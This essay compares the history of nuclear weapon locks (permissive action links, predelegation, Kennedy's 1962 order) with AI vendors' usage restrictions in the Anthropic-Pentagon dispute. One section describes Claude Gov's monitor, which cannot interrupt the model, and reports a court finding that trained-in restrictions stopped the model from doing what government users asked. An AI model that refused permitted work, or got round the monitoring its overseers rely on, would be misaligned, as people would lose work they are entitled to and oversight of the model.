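# What nuclear weapon use-control history teaches about restricting military AI

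## What is nuclear use control, and what is a usage restriction on an AI model?

Nuclear use control is the set of devices and procedures that let authorized people use a nuclear weapon and prevent anyone else from using it. Starting in 1962, the United States fitted coded locks to its nuclear weapons. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now limit what armed forces may do with them, and one such company, Anthropic, is in court with the US Department of Defense over the limits it set. (The department, here called the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Both practices raise the question of whether a military tool can be locked and still work when its owner needs it.

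### The always/never problem

A state with nuclear weapons wants them to work every time its leaders order their use, and never otherwise. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) credits the name "always/never problem" to Peter Feaver, who wrote about civilian control of the American arsenal in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). People inside the US nuclear establishment call it the "always/never rule".

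Feaver explained the "always" and "never" demands to a Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). "Never" is easier to grasp, since a single detonation could escalate to general nuclear war. "Always" rests on deterrence. If an adversary believes that a clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike first and early in a crisis. A lock with a reputation for jamming would therefore be dangerous even if no president ever ordered the use of nuclear weapons.

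A measure that helps with one demand tends to hurt the other. Feaver's example is predelegation, in which leaders authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances without a fresh order. Predelegation makes it harder for an enemy to paralyse the arsenal by killing the leadership, but it also raises the chance that a confused or disobedient officer fires. Requiring a code from a distant headquarters stops a disobedient officer from firing, but it may also stop an obedient one whose radio is dead.

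The weight each demand deserves depends on what the weapons are for. Brendan Green, a political scientist, pointed out in War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that plans for a first strike or for battlefield use often need speed and coordination, while a plan to retaliate does not necessarily need a quick response. He also thought the need for "always" was weaker in peacetime than in a crisis, though the threat of unauthorised use is also lower in peacetime. Feaver concluded that no single setting is best and that nobody should treat the problem as solved. The question about locks is therefore how much a given lock reduces reliability and how much protection it adds.

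### Safety and use control

A nuclear weapon can go off at the wrong time by accident or because somebody set it off, and American practice treats these as separate dangers. The first standard in *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), the Department of Defense directive that sets standards for nuclear weapons, is to prevent a nuclear yield in accidents. The second is to prevent people from deliberately arming, launching or releasing the weapons without proper orders. Measures that serve the first standard are safety measures, and those that serve the second are use control.

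The Department of Defense sets numerical safety limits for nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, its chance of premature nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. For a credible accident, such as a plane crash or a lightning strike, the limit is one in a million. The chapter distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that the weapon performs as its designers intended.

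Use control has to work against a person who can study the lock and try again, so the official definitions don't require it to hold indefinitely. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines the term as the application of systems, devices or procedures that allow timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation. A lock meets this definition if it delays a thief long enough for troops to recover the weapon. The definition also covers both halves of the always/never problem, so a device that blocked everyone, including the President, would fail as use control.

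Use control and safety partly overlap. Some weapons carry a sensor that blocks the arming circuit until it detects the motions of a real flight, which guards against both a dropped bomb and a person trying to set one off on the ground. An older manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), calls use control and safety "inseparable" because engineers who add a lock must check that it does not make the weapon less safe. The distinction is still useful because a measure that serves one purpose may not serve the other. Lightning protection, for example, does not stop a mutinous crew from using a weapon.

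### Authority and ability

"Authority is not the same thing as ability," Lewis and Tertrais write. Authority to order nuclear use is a legal and political matter, and in the United States only the President has it. Ability is the physical means to use a weapon. The President cannot personally launch anything, but the crews who handle the missiles and bombs could use them without authority if nothing prevented them.

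Much of use control consists of preventing crews from being able to use a nuclear weapon before the President authorizes it. One method is to divide that ability between people. Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and at various points in the chain of command two people must act together. Another method is to withhold something the crew needs, usually a code. An authentication code proves that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, while an enabling code unlocks the missile or warhead. The order and the code reach the crew through the people, messages and equipment between the President and the weapon, which together may be called the release path. If the release path breaks, the crew receives neither the order nor the code, even if the crew is loyal and the weapon works.

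A state cannot withhold the ability to fire its nuclear weapons forever, because someone has to be able to fire them. Vipin Narang, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019) that every nuclear state at some point passes the ability to use its weapons to those who would fire them, whoever holds the authority to order their use, and that states differ over when they do so.

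Custody, the physical and legal possession of a weapon, is a separate matter. Some American weapons in Europe were meant for allied forces to deliver in war. Under the procedure in the 1996 manual, an American unit hands over such a weapon only after valid orders have reached the allied unit through NATO commanders and the American unit through American commanders. Until then, the allied unit has no bomb, even if its aircraft is ready and its crew is trained for the mission.

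### The permissive action link

The best-known use-control device is the permissive action link, or PAL. The Department of Defense defines it as a device "included in or attached to a nuclear weapon system" that prevents arming, launching or both until someone enters "a prescribed, discrete code or combination". A PAL may include equipment and cabling outside the weapon.

Suppose a bomb with a PAL is in storage at an air base near a likely front line. The circuit that prepares the bomb for arming will not work until someone enters the right code. A thief who steals the bomb cannot use it as a nuclear weapon, and neither can an officer of the unit guarding it who decides on his own that the war has started. When the President orders its use, the order and the code come down the release path, the crew checks that the order is genuine, and somebody enters the code. After that, the bomb works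 like one without a PAL. The PAL controls only whether the people with the bomb can use it yet. It does not affect the choice of target or whether the strike is wise or legal.

A PAL's effectiveness also depends on the rules and people around it. Feaver distinguished the hardware (the lock), the "software" (the rules on who holds the codes and who may pass them on) and the "wetware" (the people). He told the senators that reviews had found faults in the rules and the people more often than in the equipment. Units that found a procedure cumbersome had devised work-arounds that their superiors did not fully understand.

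### AI models and the limits their makers set

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks, in response to instructions in ordinary language. Its behaviour comes from its model weights, a vast set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the program has learned the patterns in an enormous body of text. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and retrain it. With access to other software, a model can work as an agent, carrying out a series of steps with little or no further direction. Because no programmer writes the behaviour line by line, a model sometimes acts in ways its makers did not intend.

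A company that builds a model and sells access to it, here called a vendor, is selling the use of a general-purpose tool rather than a weapon in the ordinary sense. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how this worked for Claude, Anthropic's model. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses.

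A model that summarises intercepted messages could also help pick targets if it were connected to the right systems, so vendors write rules about uses. A usage restriction is any limit, contractual or technical, that an AI company sets on what a customer may do with its model. The commercial version of Claude has both kinds. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov is less restricted. Its monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and the monitor cannot interrupt the model. Its usage policy is also looser and allows, for example, offensive cyber operations.

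The policy for Pentagon work kept two bans throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. The second is an example of a contractual lock. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose their targets and attack them automatically, with no person "in the loop" at any point. His definition excludes partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a sequence in which the model identifies an object, classifies it as a military target, determines that the conditions for attack hold, and launches the strike.

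If a military unit connected Claude Gov to an armed drone and let the model run that sequence alone, the unit would breach the usage policy, but it would not need an unlock code. The District Court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The D.C. Circuit instead emphasized the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude through training, which it said had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Both descriptions can be true up to a point, because the ban on autonomous weapons was in the contract, while training may lead a model to refuse a task whatever the contract permits. A PAL has no equivalent of such a refusal, because it opens whenever someone enters the right code, unless it is broken.

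Amodei also gave different kinds of reasons for the two bans. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons would put American troops and civilians at risk. In nuclear terms, this is mostly a safety concern, because it is about weapons failing to work as intended. Mass surveillance worried him mainly because it might work as intended and give a government a comprehensive picture of any citizen's life from data it can legally buy.

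The Pentagon prefers an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, without further limits from the vendor. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include this term in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic refused to drop its two bans, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it as a supplier. Two courts have since reached opposite rulings on measures the Pentagon took under different statutes.

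### Who restricts whom

The American government put PALs on weapons it owned, to restrict its own forces and the allies who might deliver some of those weapons. The President kept all his authority, and the locks strengthened it by keeping everyone else from using the weapons before the order came.

A usage restriction on an AI model usually points the other way. A private seller tells a government what the government may not do with a product it has bought, and the ban covers uses that the President himself may have approved. Nobody in the nuclear world would call such a use unauthorised. (It is "usually" because governments can also bind themselves. States have spent about a decade in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, without agreeing on whether they need binding rules.)

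The Pentagon objects to this. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. Amodei accepted in his statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it may choose other contractors, but he would not sell Claude without the two bans. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, a commentary by Dorsey, Schwarz and other scholars of law, ethics and engineering, argues that the central issue is who gets to interpret the law when a company and a military read it differently. That explains part of the dispute, but Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because it thought the law permits too much, and agreeing on how to read the law would not remove that objection.

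Who restricts whom also affects who is responsible for the always/never problem. With PALs, one government weighed the risk of a weapon that fails against the risk of a weapon in the wrong hands, and it could alter the lock if it had judged badly. With a usage restriction, the vendor decides what the model must never do, and the armed forces suffer the consequences if the model is unavailable when they need it. They can't change the vendor's terms on their own, but they can bargain or buy from someone else, or the government can try to compel the vendor, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

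## Why did the United States decide to lock its nuclear weapons in Europe?

The American programme to lock nuclear weapons grew out of a dispute in Congress over who really held the bombs the United States had stationed with its European allies. Members of Congress inspected the bases in late 1960. About eighteen months later, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American units.

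### American custody on paper

Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it unlawful for any person, including a foreign government, to transfer or possess an atomic weapon. In 1958 the Eisenhower administration asked Congress to relax other parts of the Act so that it could share more with its allies. In return, officials promised Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American forces would keep custody of the nuclear components and hold them apart from the aircraft or missiles meant to carry them. Ramey recalled this promise in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, a paper he wrote as head of the committee's staff.

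The promise did not last long. The United States supplied Thor and Jupiter missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey, and they soon stood with American warheads already mounted. Launching one required two keys, one held by an American officer and one by an officer of the host country. Ramey thought this gave the United States joint custody at most. The Pentagon did not officially tell the committee about the two keys until the committee asked.

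Fighter aircraft did not even have a second key. In January 1960 a legal memorandum in the committee's files examined a plan to arm British interceptors with American air-defence weapons. Nobody could remove the nuclear part of these weapons and store it separately, so the British aircraft would carry them whole. If an aircraft landed without firing, "custody" would revert to the United States, which implied that the United States did not have custody during the flight. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that no transfer would take place, and that if one did, it would happen only in the face of hostilities, when the President's constitutional powers would cover it. The memorandum said the question was not clear-cut, but found good arguments that the plan broke the law.

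The committee had seen the meaning of "custody" stretched before. After 1946 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the whole American stockpile. The armed services argued that they could not rely on weapons they did not hold. By 1959 they had full custody of every weapon at their own storage sites, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Ramey wrote that "fictions" about custody had grown up between the commission and the Pentagon during those years, and he wanted to know whether the same fictions now applied to weapons stationed with foreign forces.

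### The inspection of 1960

A subcommittee of the Joint Committee toured NATO bases in November and December 1960, with Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, as a consultant. *Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015), a memoir by a friend of his, describes fighters at bases in Germany that had German pilots and were ready to take off at short notice with American nuclear bombs already loaded. The only safeguard against a German pilot starting a war on his own was an American soldier with an automatic rifle at the end of the runway, whose job was to shoot if a pilot tried to take off with a nuclear weapon without authority.

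The story of the sentry has become the standard account of the permissive action link's origin, and Bartman (2026) tells it much the same way in *Harold Agnew*, an article for Los Alamos. The story comes from Agnew and people who knew him, but its substance matches what committee members said at the time. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), the transcript of a closed hearing in September 1962, the chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about the trip. Holifield said that the Americans had kept only "token custody". He complained that the Pentagon had left both the security and the possession of weapons to a foreign nation, citing the alert aircraft on the runway. He said that the "fiction of possession" survived, while in some cases the allies had the weapons. Senator Wallace Bennett,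 who had served on the subcommittee, agreed that the fiction no longer matched the facts.

Holifield feared more than the actions of a single pilot. He thought some host governments were unstable or open to Communist infiltration, and he worried about spies, saboteurs and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which local officers might seize the weapons. He also worried about communications. At one base, the inspectors found that the Americans relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander in Paris.

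The inspectors also found a safety fault. Someone had pulled the safing wire out of a bomb and pushed it only partway back in. Garwin explains that the small propeller that helped to arm the bomb could then turn in the airflow under the wing, so a hard landing that shook the bomb loose would have been much more likely to cause a nuclear explosion. A coded lock was meant to stop a pilot from causing an explosion deliberately, which was a different problem, but Agnew discussed both problems with the same engineer when he got home.

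### An idea and two laboratories

The committee had asked Agnew and a second consultant, John Foster of the Livermore weapons laboratory, to look into electronic locks. According to Holifield, after what they had seen in Europe, Agnew raised the possibility of an electronic device whose master control would stay with Americans. A sentry can protect a bomb only while he is alive, awake and willing to shoot. With a coded lock on the bomb, a pilot who got past the sentry would still need the code to use it.

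Fred Iklé and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had proposed a code requirement before Agnew did, in a 1958 report, though Garwin writes that Agnew learned of this only in 2012. Agnew had access to people who could act on the idea. He took it to Donald Cotter at the Sandia laboratory, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, and a member of the Atomic Energy Commission had also been on the trip. The laboratories started work at once and told the committee that they could have a device ready quickly. Sandia National Laboratories' *1960s*, the laboratory's own chronology, dates the first lock to 1960. If the trip prompted that lock, it must have been a very early version.

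The military disliked both the concept and the name. Garwin remembers the original name as "preventive action link", while Holifield in 1962 still spoke of a "Prescribed Action Link". Changing the first word to "permissive" kept the initials and, in Garwin's account, removed much of the opposition. One Air Force commander also saw an advantage in the locks because they would let him station his weapons more widely.

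By the spring of 1962 the laboratories were developing two different devices. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited both laboratories and compared the devices in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). Sandia had a simple combination lock, intended mainly for the Jupiter missiles, that would be ready that autumn. It guarded against deliberate misuse but not against tampering or sabotage, and would delay an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart by two to four hours. Livermore wanted a system that would also protect against allies seizing a weapon, thieves stealing one, or saboteurs trying to fire or ruin one. That system was complicated and needed a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time. It would take several years to perfect, and engineers could not add it to existing weapons.

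Taylor also noticed that the scientists were working on their own initiative and had set their own objectives. Nobody in government had told them which weapons to protect, how well and by when, or who in the chain of command would hold the codes.

### The administration makes up its mind

The committee sent Kennedy its report soon after he took office in January 1961, recommending electronic devices. Shipments of warheads for allied forces largely stopped while officials studied the problem. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed an "interlock" that would keep a weapon inert until somebody unlocked it. According to the National Security Archive's notes on the documents, reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, Stern thought an electronic version was years away. A mechanical one could come sooner but would not stop commanders in the field from using the weapons too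 early.

John Pender, a State Department lawyer who read Stern's paper in July 1961, saw a legal difficulty. An ally could still seize a locked bomb as easily as before, so a lock might not settle the argument with Congress over custody. But it would probably remove the main reason for seizing one, because the ally would be unable to use it.

A paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought the existing arrangements were satisfactory, alarmed Pender more than the allies did. His memorandum, published online by The President and the Bomb as *Atomic Stockpiles* (2018), records his impression that units in the field would fire when they thought themselves under attack, "without awaiting a decision by the President". These fears were mostly about American officers, and locking only allied weapons would not have addressed them.

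The Berlin crisis made the matter urgent. At the end of August 1961, Kennedy asked for a quick review of control over nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. A task force under General Earle Partridge reported that October that the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate. It called for further steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies, and urged the government to give priority to developing and producing permissive links.

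### The briefing of 1 May 1962

The administration then decided to resume the shipments before it had any locks to fit to the weapons. It explained this decision to the committee on 1 May 1962, in a meeting that an official recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that about 500 warheads for allied forces were already in Europe. The plan would add roughly 1,000: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. The record gives a total of about 1,580 by 1 July, although its figures add up to roughly 1,525. These figures exclude the weapons that American units in Europe held for their own use.

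Some of Gilpatric's reasons for the plan were military. Norstad wanted his NATO forces to be able to strike Soviet targets themselves, and the Soviet troops facing those forces had nuclear weapons. The United States had also sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads, and now felt bound to supply the warheads. Gilpatric conceded that this was putting the cart before the horse, and Senator Henry Jackson called the plan proliferation.

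Kennedy's conditions included giving Turkish strike aircraft no nuclear weapons for the time being and keeping the powerful two-stage kind off all aircraft on quick-reaction alert, American or allied. He had also ordered top priority for installing permissive links on the Jupiters, with other weapons to follow. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, thought work on the Jupiters could start late that summer and finish between the end of the year and the following autumn. When Holifield asked about the order of events, Gilpatric answered that the warheads would go before the locks were ready.

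Later in the meeting, a committee aide asked whether the government would publish its custody arrangements for alert aircraft. Officials said it had already done so in general terms, but they did not want to give details until the permissive link had made American custody "more effective". With this answer, they came close to admitting that the committee's 1960 complaint was valid.

### Wiesner's memorandum

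Holifield had arranged for Agnew to meet Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Wiesner, with Garwin among his helpers, put the locks on a fast track. On 29 May 1962 he sent Kennedy a memorandum, which survives with the President's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner began with the question that Taylor had found unanswered: what were the locks for? He listed four possible objectives, in rising order of technical difficulty:

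1. to protect weapons against a single psychotic individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or combat;
4. to make sure that an organised group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized by force.

Wiesner wrote that existing precautions already dealt at least partly with the psychotic individual, and that the first locks would give further and "probably decisive" protection. The locks would also "certainly deter" unauthorised use by the troops who held the weapons. He chose the word "deter" carefully, since Taylor had just reported that the Jupiter lock would cause a delay of a few hours. The locks were not enough against forcible seizure. That would take a mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock and make the weapon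 work without the code, and nobody had developed one. Wiesner's review did not cover the legal and political requirements.

So the available equipment addressed some of the committee's worries much better than others. It was well suited to stopping the German pilot, who could hardly dismantle a bomb in flight, but not the rebellious colonels, who might have hours to work on a captured warhead. It was unclear whether the equipment satisfied the Atomic Energy Act.

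Wiesner admitted the hardware "leaves something to be desired". Bombs and longer-range missiles would mostly get an electromechanical code lock, while some bombs and the shorter-range weapons would get simpler measures. There was nothing yet for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front. He did not think the locks would make the weapons less reliable, and in an emergency a headquarters could give the code to the American officer on site.

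The Atomic Energy Commission had priced five versions of a crash programme:

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick-reaction alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
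| III | All weapons for allied NATO forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III, plus American forces' weapons committed and dispersed to NATO, except those on American delivery systems in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV, plus the American weapons in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

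Locking every allied weapon would thus have cost $10.2 million. Locking the American ones too would have more than doubled the cost and taken eight months longer, but Wiesner considered even the widest option cheap. He told Kennedy that the choice could rest purely on policy rather than on engineering or money. Whatever Kennedy chose, Wiesner wanted an improved electronic lock built into all future weapons, and he wanted research on weapon self-destruction.

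Garwin gives a much higher cost than Wiesner, $140 million, based on $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons in Europe. He says the White House calculated this only after it had fast-tracked the locks, and the number of weapons may reflect a later, larger stockpile. Wiesner's figure is better evidence of what Kennedy knew when he decided, and it nearly matches the $23.3 million that the administration later requested from Congress.

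### Kennedy's order

Kennedy chose Option V. His order of 6 June 1962, National Security Action Memorandum 160, committed the government to buy locks for every nuclear weapon that NATO commands already had or were due to receive, whether American or allied forces were to use it. He directed the Secretary of Defense to submit an installation schedule after consulting the Secretary of State about the political implications of locking both the weapons that belonged to American units and those meant for allies. He also directed the Atomic Energy Commission to urgently pursue more advanced devices.

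The order does not explain why Kennedy went beyond the allied weapons, which had caused all the trouble in Congress. One possible reason is concern about American forces. Wiesner's third objective covered "our own or allied" forces, and Pender's memorandum shows that some officials had worried about American units as early as July 1961. Diplomacy probably mattered too, because locking only the allied weapons would have shown the Germans and Italians that Washington distrusted them. Holifield told Lemnitzer that people from the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department kept pressing a principle of "uniformity" on the committee. They had already applied it to two-stage weapons, which were removed from American alert aircraft because allied aircraft could not have them.

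Accounts of the programme often confuse the order to install the locks with their installation. Bartman writes that the locks went onto all American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, and Wikipedia gives that September as the completion date. Neither date is plausible, because Wiesner expected the chosen option to take until August 1964 on a crash basis, and Holifield's committee was still discussing the request for money to develop and produce the devices when it met in September 1962.

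By then the committee had doubts about the programme it had started. It supported Kennedy's decision to develop and install permissive links, but it did not want them on every weapon before anyone had experience of using them. Holifield said the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". He saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships, where no foreigner could reach them and a lock might only cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed, but worried more that a hastily designed lock could disarm American forces in a war.

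## Why did commanders fear the locks would fail in war, and what answered them?

When General Lemnitzer testified in September 1962, he was about to succeed Norstad as NATO's commander in Europe and take responsibility for the weapons Kennedy had ordered locked. He had some doubts about the lock's mechanism, but he was more afraid that the code would not arrive.

### Lemnitzer's case

Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the Joint Chiefs of Staff understood the purpose of the lock, then called a permissive link, and thought it useful in certain areas. But he objected to adopting it too quickly, and perhaps to adopting it at all where only Americans held the weapons. He said a device "hurried through" might prevent commanders from using their weapons effectively, and American forces would then be "disarmed, in effect".

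He then said that communications along the release path would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters or the lines failed, American troops would be left with weapons that did not work.

The state of communications in Europe supported him. In February 1961 Wiesner and Stern briefed Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, on the safety of nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records that Wiesner mentioned a four-hour communication delay at one place in the NATO area and, at another, aircraft carrying American bombs that could take off within five minutes. Censors have removed the names of both places. A four-hour delay might not matter for a bomb in a depot, but an enemy could destroy an aircraft on alert long before its code arrived. According to briefing scripts that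 Lemnitzer sent to the White House (*Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, 1962), the American air force in Europe had 45 nuclear aircraft and 48 missiles on alert in September 1962.

Senior commanders were vulnerable too. Stern told Acheson that a few weapons on Washington, Omaha and Norfolk could kill them and in theory prevent anyone from ever giving the "go" signal to American strategic forces. If the codes were kept in the same few places, destroying those places would also make every locked weapon useless. That would give an enemy an incentive to strike first, which the "always" demand is meant to remove.

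Holifield's congressional committee, which had first asked for locks, shared the generals' worry about putting them on weapons wholly in American hands. It had written to the President that locks on American ships might cause needless delay. The committee wanted locks used selectively, against spies and saboteurs in places where foreigners surrounded the weapon.

Holifield and Lemnitzer both assumed that the threat came from foreigners. But a lock on a ship guards mainly against the ship's own crew, and Wiesner's list of objectives had included preventing unauthorised use by American forces. Whether such a lock was worth a possible delay depended on how far American officers could be trusted under extreme pressure, which neither man discussed.

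### Safety against readiness

The Joint Chiefs had argued in the spring of 1961 that readiness ruled out absolute security. Their paper alarmed John Pender at the State Department, whose memorandum quotes its premise that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". The chiefs reasoned that military need therefore had to be balanced against trust within NATO, faith in military discipline, American law and international politics. They judged the weapons in Europe "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed upon them".

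Pender complained that such phrases made it impossible to tell where the military had lowered its standards, or by how much. He also disagreed with the chiefs, who seemed to think the balancing was mainly their job. Pender thought the chiefs should say what readiness required, other departments should judge the legal and diplomatic consequences, and the President should settle any disagreement.

He called the chiefs' premise a "false issue" without fully explaining why, but his analysis of Stern's proposed interlock suggests a reason. An electronic lock with its own communications network would improve both safety and readiness. It would restrain a commander who distrusted his communications and might fire early because he dared not wait. It could also help a commander who might otherwise lose his weapons while waiting for an order that never came. He would see his warhead become armed and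 could treat that as a final warning or even as the order to fire.

It was also years away. The locks available in 1962 had no network of their own, and a combination lock cannot by itself make a bomb more likely to work. The chiefs were right about the equipment they were going to get, at least if we consider only the lock and not what it might allow them to do with the weapon.

Pender also noticed that the chiefs' paper showed a suspicion of anything that would let someone bypass the established chain of command. He thought that an electronic lock, "carried to its ultimate conclusion", might let the President control the final arming of a weapon. That appealed to people who wanted firmer civilian control, but less to generals.

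### Wiesner's answer

Wiesner had replied to most of these points before Lemnitzer testified. In the White House memorandum of 29 May 1962, he considered whether fitting "development quality hardware" in a hurry would make the weapons less reliable. He wrote that the equipment and the method of installing it were simple, and that he believed people now generally agreed it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. He gave Kennedy no failure rate or test results. His judgement was plausible for a simple mechanism, but Lemnitzer's remark about a hurried device suggests that the agreement was less general than Wiesner thought.

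Wiesner conceded that a locked weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive from a higher headquarters. He called this a "communication and management problem" that could be very simple or very complex, depending on which level of command held the codes and whether different weapons had different ones. If many weapons share a code, a headquarters can send it easily, but a single leak exposes them all. Separate codes limit the damage from a leak, but then each weapon's crew must receive the right one in the middle of a war.

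Wiesner argued that, in the simplest arrangement, a headquarters could send the unlocking code wherever it could send a "go code". The ability to send a go code was presumably necessary "if any control is to exist". This was his best point, because a unit that cannot receive an order is not supposed to fire, and a lock would prevent only that unauthorized firing.

He also proposed that in an emergency, someone in authority could give the code to the American custodian with the unit, which would return the weapon to the readiness it had before the lock. The locks could then restrict use in peacetime and be relaxed in a crisis, when the need for "always" is greater. But once the custodian has the code, the lock no longer restrains him, or anyone who can force him to reveal it. Authorities also have to release the code before communications fail, and a surprise attack, the case that worried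 Lemnitzer most, might leave no time for that.

### The size of the loss

Simple arithmetic shows which of these worries mattered most. The figures here are invented. Suppose a weapon works 90 per cent of the time, its lock opens 99.9 per cent of the time when someone enters the right code, and a message from headquarters gets through 80 per cent of the time. Success means that the unit uses the weapon when the President wants it used.

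| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Unit waits for an order; no lock | 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.720 |
| Unit waits for an order; the code comes with it | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Unit waits for an order; the code comes separately, by an equally unreliable route | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.999 | 0.575 |
| Unit may fire when cut off; no lock | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Unit may fire when cut off, but only headquarters has the code | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.999 | 0.719 |
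| Unit may fire when cut off, and its custodian already has the code | 0.90 × 0.999 | 0.899 |

For a unit that waits for orders, the lock lowers the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Raising the reliability of messages from 80 to 80.1 per cent would more than make up for this. A badly made lock that opened only 95 per cent of the time would reduce the chance of success to 68.4 per cent. Lemnitzer was therefore right to insist on a sound device, though engineers could test for that fault and correct it before a war.

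Sending the code separately from the order makes failure much more likely, because both messages then have to arrive. This supports Wiesner's preference for simple procedures and is a reason to avoid the special communications network that Livermore's more ambitious lock required.

The biggest loss, from 0.900 to 0.719, is for a unit that would otherwise fire without hearing from anyone. Almost all of it comes from the missing code rather than the lock's machinery. The dispute about reliability was therefore mostly about whether units should be able to fire when cut off, which is a question of predelegation.

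The averages leave out a problem that supports Lemnitzer's position. The calculation treats each failure as independent, but an explosion that destroys a headquarters cuts off all its units at once. A success rate of 0.719 could mean that about 72 of every hundred weapons work on any given day, or that about 90 work on most days and none on the worst day. An enemy planning a first strike would try to cause that total failure.

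The table also leaves out the "never" side, because it counts only occasions when the President wants the weapon used. Radios fail in peacetime too, and under the arrangement that scores 0.900, a frightened officer with a dead radio can start a war.

### Predelegation

General Partridge's task force reported in October 1961 that American units in Europe with nuclear weapons had official instructions not to fire them, or even make final preparations, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe, according to the archive notes that OpEdNews reprinted. The scripts that Lemnitzer sent to the White House a year later said that nobody could use an American nuclear weapon until the President had authorised it.

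That was accurate only if it included authority that a President had given years earlier. Eisenhower had begun with air defence. His original authorisation, which *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* dates to 18 April 1956, allowed nuclear weapons to be used under specified conditions against air attacks on the United States and its coastal zones. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, consider predelegation easier to justify for defensive weapons of this kind because they are effective only if used quickly. They would also explode mainly over the United States and Canada, so a mistaken use would put less pressure on an enemy to escalate.

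On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a wider authorisation, but officials took more than two years to turn it into instructions. In late 1959 he approved orders for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* calls the authority an emergency measure, necessary because an attack might disrupt communications. Lemnitzer started from the same assumption about communications in 1962.

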